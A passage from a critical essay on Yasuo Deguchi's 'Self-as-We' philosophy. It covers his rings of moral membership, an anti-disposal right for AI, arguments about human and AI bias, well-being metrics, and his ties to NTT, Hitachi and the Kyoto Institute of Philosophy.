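However, Deguchi arranges the members of a "WE" like the rings of a tree, with active agents in the innermost ring. When rights conflict, an inner ring normally takes priority over an outer one. For conflicts within a ring, he recommends looking for interests that both sides share, and refers readers to "The WE-turn of Values". Humans are in the innermost ring because they are active moral agents, and an AI that became one would join them. A newborn baby, who has no moral will yet, would seem to belong further out, which Deguchi presumably does not intend.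 Unlike in 2024, he does not make fear of death a condition for joining.

Deguchi places today's AI in the outermost ring, where members have only one guaranteed right, which he calls the anti-disposal right. Nobody may throw them away without a special reason, such as damage beyond repair or harm to society. Owners become "keepers", who must reuse or recycle what they no longer need. A company that deleted an old chatbot only because a newer one was cheaper to run would apparently violate this right. In Deguchi's view, people can also punish a bad AI without making it suffer, by suspending this right and then switching the AI off or scrapping it.

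A rule against needless waste is attractive, but people can have a duty not to waste things without owing it to the things themselves. A machine that could suffer or be afraid would have a much better claim to being owed such a duty. The fear-of-death condition of 2024 has faults, but it was at least based on something that might matter to the machine, unlike mere membership of a "WE".

### Human unemployment

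Deguchi gives the ministry's study group another reason to rethink the relationship, warning of "human unemployment", by which he means more than the loss of jobs. If people base their self-esteem on being the most intelligent beings on Earth, AI could take away their sense of being irreplaceable and of having a reason to exist. The phrase goes back at least to his 2023 book, since Kyoto University lists it among the book's topics.

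He proposes to "dissolve" the problem by giving self-esteem a different basis. He argues that each "I" is irreplaceable to its "WE" because it can't act alone and because a system without an "I" is no longer a "WE". No advance in AI can change that, so he calls the resulting self-esteem immune to the singularity, the point at which AI overtakes human intelligence. But the argument shows only that a "WE" needs some "I", which is true by definition. It doesn't need a particular "I", because if someone else rides the bicycle, there is still a "WE" and the original rider has been replaced.

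His other answer is that human intelligence will always be needed. His model is how physicists have measured quantities such as the speed of light since the mid-nineteenth century. Different methods gave different results because each had a hidden bias that nobody could detect by using that method alone. Physicists therefore measured the same quantity in many ways and, roughly speaking, took the average, so that the biases cancelled out. Deguchi thinks the same holds for all knowledge. Humans are perhaps too attached to their own perspective, while current AI perhaps averages things too much. Each therefore needs the other to expose its bias, even if AI becomes far more capable than humans. He opposes making AI as humanlike as possible because it would then share the human bias.

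This is a better argument than the one about irreplaceability, but it proves less than he claims. Suppose that human and AI errors are independent and centred on zero, and that the human errors are typically ten times as large. A simple average of the two answers would then be about five times less accurate than the AI's answer alone. The best weighting would give the human answer only about 1 per cent:

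human weight = 1² / (1² + 10²) = 1/101

So the human contribution never quite disappears, but it can become too small to be worth the trouble. The second opinion also may not have to come from a human. Several AI systems with different designs could check one another, provided they hadn't all learned the same bias from the same human texts.

### Who decides whether a "WE" is better?

Deguchi says the "WE" has a duty to improve itself and entrusts this to all its members. Some members, such as stones and bicycles, have no opinions, so the people must judge what counts as an improvement, and they will often disagree. The idea of the empty centre rules out dictators and slaveholders, but it doesn't settle whether a town is better with more surveillance and less crime. The fellowship model makes the difficulty worse because it requires AI to block uses that promote inequality. In practice, whoever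 trains the AI would decide what counts as inequality for all its users, which would put the trainer rather close to the centre that is supposed to be empty.

The contributor who quotes the 2023 book makes a more serious charge, that the duty to improve the "WE" is itself totalitarian. He argues that Deguchi treats the "WE" as existing before the "I" and subordinates the "I" to it. Everyone in a bad "WE", including its victims, then has a duty to reform it. Deguchi says that responsibility for a bicycle accident varies with each member's role, but the contributor says Deguchi doesn't apply this to the duty to improve. A man who beats his wife could therefore tell her that she shares the responsibility for improving their "WE".

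The contributor would rather people dropped the idea of moralising technology. Drawing on Daoist thought, he asks how technology can help them find better ways of living, a process he calls "daoing". He also doubts that AI needs to be moral to be a companion. People have long treated pets, and sometimes trees and stones, as another "I", and he thinks they now do the same with chatbots. This habit is a simpler explanation of why an AI might look like a person than the emergence of an e-person.

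The charge of subordination is partly unfair, because Deguchi insists that the "I" never dissolves into the "WE". The empty-centred "WE", which he described before the criticism appeared, also gives him a reply about the violent husband. A man who makes his wife serve him has occupied the centre, so he must give it up. But his wife still has the duty under this reply. The distinction between active and passive agents in the 2026 slides doesn't remove it either, since a battered wife is as much an active agent as her husband.

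An empty centre also protects members only from one another, not from the group as a whole. People in a village with no leader can still make life miserable for anyone who is different, even if none of them monopolises anything. To rule that out, Deguchi needs the idea he left undefined in 2023, a "WE" soft enough to let its members refuse what the others want.

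## How does he present the idea as a contribution to well-being and the economy?

Deguchi holds that the subject of well-being, like that of action, is a "WE". To find out whether life is going well, people would then have to ask how the "WE" is doing as well as how they themselves are doing. Two large companies, NTT and Hitachi, have worked with him on this idea.

### From a shared self to shared well-being

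In his abstract for the 2024 workshop at CAPE, Kyoto University, Deguchi bases the WE-turn of values on the WE-turn of action. For responsibility, the link is the familiar idea that whoever acts is responsible. Well-being needs a different link, because the one who acts is often not the one who benefits, as when a nurse gives an injection and the patient gets better. That link is probably the self. If well-being is always the well-being of a self, and the self is a "WE", then well-being belongs to the "WE".

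On a modest reading, part of my well-being lies in the state of the groups and places I belong to, so improving them improves my life, just as a parent's life goes better when the family does well. Few people would disagree with that. On a stronger reading, only the "WE" has well-being, and someone who wears himself out for a flourishing group is not badly off. Deguchi's formula, I ∈ WE = Self, suggests the stronger reading. But he also forbids members to exploit one another, which makes little sense unless individual members can be badly off.

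Another difficulty is that a "WE" has no mind. Philosophers usually explain well-being as pleasure, as getting what one wants, or as having certain goods such as health and friendship. The first two explanations don't fit a system of riders, roads and oxygen, which doesn't feel or want anything. This may be why Deguchi writes "well-being (or well-going)" when he lists the values he wants to shift from "I" to "WE". A bicycle ride can go well even though the system has no feelings. But a burglary can also go well, so well-going cannot be all that makes a "WE" good.

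### A life as one long action

People usually judge well-being over a whole life, but each "WE" lasts only as long as its action. In his 2026 slides for the communications ministry, Deguchi deals with this by treating a life as one very long joint action. He draws the "WE" of each short action as a circle, with its members as points inside, and stacks the circles in order of time to form a "WE tube". A line represents the person and never leaves the tube, while a bicycle's line enters when the ride begins and leaves when the rider sits down at a desk.

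He then asks what gives such a life its meaning. He suggests that everything that exists is on a conveyor belt towards its end. Animals travel from birth to death, and stones from the Earth's mantle back into it. Many of these journeys stop early, so completing one becomes valuable. But because chance largely decides who dies young, Deguchi locates the value in keeping the attitude of seeing the journey through for as long as one lives. A small child who dies of an illness can do this as fully as someone who dies at ninety.

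He calls this "existential value" and lists it separately from well-being, which he describes there as a matter of happiness. He also gives it a WE-turn, arguing that since the traveller is a "WE", a person should care about the journeys of its other members too.

The idea is humane, especially in what it implies about short lives. But existential value can't apply to everything on the belt, because a stone has no attitude to its journey. The idea is also unclear about sacrifice. Deguchi says that people act out stories about their lives on top of the biological journey, such as staking one's life on a mission. A firefighter who dies rescuing a stranger completes that story by ending the biological journey early. Deguchi expects people to swing between several such stories, but he gives no rule for deciding which journey matters more.

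### "The Value Century"

Deguchi presented a version of the idea to a business audience in March 2025, in a keynote called "The Value Century" at the yearly symposium of Hitachi's laboratory at Kyoto University. Hitachi published an English report, but the wording may be a translator's.

In the keynote, he described value as what gives actions a common direction. Getting up, going to work and changing jobs are separate actions, but a value held for decades ties them together, so one could see a whole life as a single action. Companies and universities can do something similar by putting their values into words that all their members understand. This account doesn't explain which values are worth having, since shared values also coordinate a criminal gang.

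He called the twentieth century the century of science, technology and economics. Progress in these fields did not always make people happier, he said, and it did not end war, so efficiency cannot be the only goal. He expects economists to pay more attention to well-being, but he doubts they will find a single number to measure it. The environment has usable indicators, such as temperature or carbon dioxide, whereas ideas of virtue and well-being vary between societies and communities.

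He presented Self-as-We near the end, as a view "diametrically opposed" to the modern Western ideal of independence, which he said schools were designed to teach. This contrast is too simple, since Aristotle thought that humans were by nature political animals, and many feminist philosophers have argued that people become autonomous only through relationships with others.

This claim is also in tension with the rest of the talk. Deguchi said that questions of value have no single right answer and that philosophers should widen the range of options. If so, Self-as-We is one option and independence is another. But he also told the audience that the independent "I" is an illusion, which would normally rule it out as an option. He could reply that the facts about action are settled while the values people build on them are open. That would be consistent, but it would let someone accept that nobody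 acts alone and still prize self-reliance.

### The Kyoto Institute of Philosophy

The keynote's slogan, a multilayered society of values, is also the goal of the Kyoto Institute of Philosophy. NTT and Deguchi founded the institute on 18 July 2023, according to *Kyoto Institute of Philosophy established by NTT* (2023), an article from Japan's science and technology agency, JST. They wanted a society in which Western and East Asian values coexist "in a way that allows for contradictions". They also planned to propose global value standards that companies could use as long-term guidelines.

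The talk of contradictions comes from Deguchi's earlier work with Garfield and Priest, who joined as co-researchers. The founders also spoke of a "paraconsistent world". In a paraconsistent logic, a contradiction does not make every other statement follow. Applied to society, the term is only a metaphor, because two neighbours who want different things do not contradict each other in the logician's sense. They need a way to live side by side or to settle the dispute.

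Deguchi and Jun Sawada, the executive chairman of NTT, co-head the institute. The Japan News' *International conference on Philosophy for Age of AI to be held* (2024) announced the institute's first Kyoto Conference a year ahead. The listed speakers included philosophers and executives, among them Markus Gabriel, a philosopher at the University of Bonn who is the institute's senior global adviser, and the heads of News Corp and the Yomiuri newspaper group.

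The conference took place on 23 and 24 September 2025. About 600 people took part, according to *The 1st Kyoto Conference 2025*, by Congrès Inc., the company that ran the event. MIT's *The Nikkei and Asahi Shinbun feature Wiebke Denecke’s call for Social Renewal* (2025) gives a figure of about 300, from some 20 countries. The two may have counted different groups. The chief executive of Ericsson, the executive chairman of Hitachi, the presidents of several Japanese universities and the mayor of Kyoto attended. Besides the panels, the conference held round tables, in which about ten people talked for 40 minutes with simultaneous interpretation.

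In his keynote, Deguchi said that one mission of the institute was to propose "diverse, multi-layered values" and help bring about a society that puts them into practice. Neither account mentions Self-as-We or the WE-turn, nor do the panel titles that MIT lists, which cover AI, trust, democracy and industry. He may well have discussed the thesis, but the organisers did not present the event that way. This is understandable, since executives can support a society of many values without believing that the self includes things such as the roads they use.

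The thesis was easier to see at a smaller event two months later, a public seminar on 17 November marking the partnership that Kyoto University had signed with the institute in June 2025. The programme, Kyoto University's *Humanities for a Multilayered Society of Values* (2025), lists ten minutes for Deguchi on the "Transformation of Value and Self" and nearly an hour for L. A. Paul, a Yale philosopher known for her work on experiences that change who a person is. In April 2026 Deguchi spoke for both the university and the institute at Japan's National Institute of Informatics, but his subject was human and AI bias.

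### Putting numbers on a "WE"

In *Social Well-being*, NTT researchers Miyamoto, Nakajima and colleagues (2022) start from a survey of 116 countries about work. Japan ranked 5th for the number of people who thought their work greatly improved other people's lives, but 95th for the number who enjoyed their jobs. The researchers conclude that Japanese people tend to sacrifice their own happiness for the group. The rankings fit that explanation, but long hours or bad managers could also explain the low ranking for enjoyment.

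Their remedy is "social well-being", which they define as connections that let individual autonomy and collective harmony coexist. They used Self-as-We as a basis for defining and measuring it, looking at both individual characteristics and the quality of relationships in a group. The definition keeps the individual's happiness separate from the group's. This is necessary because, if well-being belonged only to the "WE", the 95th place would not be a problem as long as the teams were doing well.

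NTT has also turned the thesis into a training exercise. In the Self-as-We Workshop, which NTT's *Support tools* describes, teams use a Self-as-We Scale to discuss how they work together. The scale is meant to help people who put the team's goals first and people who prefer independence understand their differences. The exercise could be useful, but the scale measures an attitude. For Deguchi, even people who prefer independence belong to a "WE", so scores on the scale are not evidence for or against his thesis.

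*Well-being policy evaluation methodology based on WE pluralism* (2023) is a more ambitious attempt, a way to judge public policies. Its starting point is the idea that a policy's contribution to well-being depends on its value both to individuals and to groups. The method then gives this idea a WE-turn, so that the two parties become a "narrow WE" and a "wide WE". Each places a positive or negative value on a policy *x*, and the overall well-being is the weighted sum. With weights that add up to one, it is

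W(x) = a × Wₙ(x) + (1 − a) × W_w(x)

where Wₙ is the value to the narrow "WE", W_w the value to the wide one, and *a* the weight of the narrow one.

Suppose a town plans a new road. The people on one street would put its value at −10, and the town as a whole at +6. If a is the street's weight, the total is 6 − 16a, so the road is worth building only if a is below 0.375. The formula helps by making the disagreement clear, but the street and the town would still argue about the weight. The formula also has no separate term for a resident who would lose her home, so her loss counts only as far as it affects the value that one of the two groups places on the road.

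*Mixbiotic society measures* (2023), subtitled "Assessment of community well-going as living system", cites Deguchi's talks and uses his term "well-going". It too assesses the community. Deguchi's doubts about a single indicator apply to all such measures. Such measures are safest for starting discussion, because a score that officials use to compare towns would soon become the kind of target he warned about.

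### What the companies' support implies

NTT was interested in Deguchi well before the institute existed. NTT (2020) names him in its announcement of "Another Me", a digital double it hopes to create by 2035. The double is meant to let people take part in several communities at once and balance work with family life. An NTT researcher told the March 2025 symposium that the team had turned to philosophers at Kyoto because it was unclear when such a double would still count as the person.

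The clearest effect of companies using "Self-as-We" is that its meaning has changed. NTT has made it the basis of its vision for sustainability, but describes that vision as starting with "the individual at the core" and then adding good relations with other people, nature and technology. This is close to the opposite of Deguchi's empty-centred "WE". NTT's version is mostly good advice to be considerate, which doesn't need a new theory of the self.

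None of this weakens the argument itself, which doesn't depend on whether a telephone company likes the conclusion. Deguchi was also lecturing on Self-as-We in 2018, five years before the institute was founded. The work has received public money too. In Deguchi (2023), a set of slides titled *WEターン* ("WE-turn"), he names two publicly funded grants for his Smart WE project with the Hitachi laboratory, one of them running until 2028. The project investigates how digital technology could improve the "well-being of WE", among settled residents or strangers who happen to share a journey.

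But there are reasons for caution. Employers have an obvious use for the idea that workers are not really independent and do well when the group does well. Deguchi is also one of the two heads of the institute that paid for the publication of "The WE-turn of Action". The paper names the institute as its funder but declares no conflict of interest, and a reader would have to know his position there to see the connection. Rein Raud, who edited the special issue, later spoke at the Kyoto Conference. Academics often appear at one another's events, and the issue included some sharp criticism of Deguchi, but the overlap does mean that the discussion in English has been largely among people whom he or the institute had reason to invite.

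Deguchi's economic proposals do not defend shareholders' interests, whatever influence his sponsors may have had on him. Kato, Deguchi and Hiroi (2024), in *WE協同企業体の構想* ("A plan for WE cooperative corporations"), call for an alternative to the capitalist economy that would reduce inequality and the use of resources. Their model is Mondragon, a group of worker-owned cooperatives in the Basque Country inspired by the priest José María Arizmendiarrieta. They propose a network with financial, industrial and research divisions, and call it "hollow", which is probably another translation of the word Deguchi elsewhere renders as "empty-centred". The anti-disposal right in his 2026 slides would also hurt any business that depends on frequent replacement.

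### When the "WE" gains and a member loses

Suppose a team agrees to work late for three months to save a project. One member, who has a small child, loses sleep and most of her evenings at home. The project succeeds and the team grows closer. If well-being belongs to the "WE", it is hard to say what she has lost.

Deguchi has several answers. No member may make the others serve them one-sidedly, so a manager who went home at five and kept the bonus would be in the wrong. But nobody breaks that rule if everyone stays late and shares the bonus equally. She also keeps the final say, at least where the decision seriously affects her own body, so she is entitled to refuse. In practice, she might agree because her colleagues expect it. Deguchi's own account of thinking, in which other people's opinions help make up the thinker, suggests that her wishes would be hard to separate from theirs. He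 recommends looking for a shared interest, which might lead the team to let her work from home, but sometimes the project does require her to work evenings.

A right would then protect her. In the 2026 slides, Deguchi defines a right as a moral consideration with some force behind it. One such force is power, which can protect people only if it is stronger than whoever would violate their rights and if the violator cannot influence it. He infers that power is always one-sided, and therefore bad in principle. He prefers mutual grooming, and would use power only as a "necessary evil" when grooming fails.

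For the woman in the example, this seems the wrong way round. The colleagues who would offer her kind words also want her to stay, and a shared dinner at the office would make it harder to leave. A labour inspector could help her because he is outside the team and doesn't depend on its goodwill. Deguchi can allow the inspector to step in, but only as a lesser evil. He sees the danger that a "we" poses to outsiders more clearly than the danger to its own members. In his notice for the workshop at CAPE, Kyoto University, he warned that "they" can easily turn into enemies, even acceptable targets for missiles, but a member who asks to go home at five can also come to be seen as one of "them".
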